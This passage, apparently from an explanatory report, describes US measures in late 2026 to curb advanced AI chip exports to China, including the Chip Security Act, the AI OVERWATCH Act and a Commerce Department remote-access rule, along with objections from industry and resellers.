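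In early December 2026, the bill was close to becoming law. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, cited unnamed sources who said that the last of the lawmakers whose consent it needed had agreed to put it in the annual defence bill, and that it had changed little. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. If the 180-day limit remains and the bill becomes law before the end of 2026, the requirement would be due by about the middle of 2027.

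Several related measures use "licence" in a different sense. An export licence is legal permission to ship a chip or provide access to it, and the chip doesn't check for that licence.

| Measure | What it does or would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Requires location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad | Cleared for the defence bill |
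| AI OVERWATCH Act | Blocks sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restricts remote access | Cleared for the defence bill |
| Commerce Department rule on remote access | Requires export licences for some overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies | In force since 19 November |
| Remote Access Security Act | Lets the department license remote access to chips if it poses a serious risk | Passed the House |

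The remote-access rule covers a case that a location check misses: a Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia that have never left their approved building. According to Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, a data centre may now need an export licence even for chips it already has, if it starts using them to supply significant computing power to a company headquartered in China. Attestation of the chip wouldn't identify the customer, so inspectors still need contracts and account records.

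The measures have opponents. NVIDIA and other companies in an industry group had argued that chip tracking was untested and might not be technically feasible, but that is harder to argue now that NVIDIA promotes its own chip-tracking software. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, opposed the AI OVERWATCH Act in January because he thought it would limit the president's options in dealing with China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee still approved the bill by 42 votes to 2.

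Some sellers also worry about how the rules affect honest customers. Richard Rudometkin, a vice president at a company that sells NVIDIA systems in Malaysia, told Martin that customers who had already passed background checks now face another layer of compliance, and that the rules could end up "vilifying an entire region". He was still willing to install Fleet Intelligence if it helped his customers get approval.

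None of the reported provisions of the Chip Security Act would make a chip stop working. The exporter would have to report a failed location check, and officials would decide what to do. According to Asianet Newsable, the bill also directs the Commerce Department to study further safeguards against misuse and theft, which could include operating licences.
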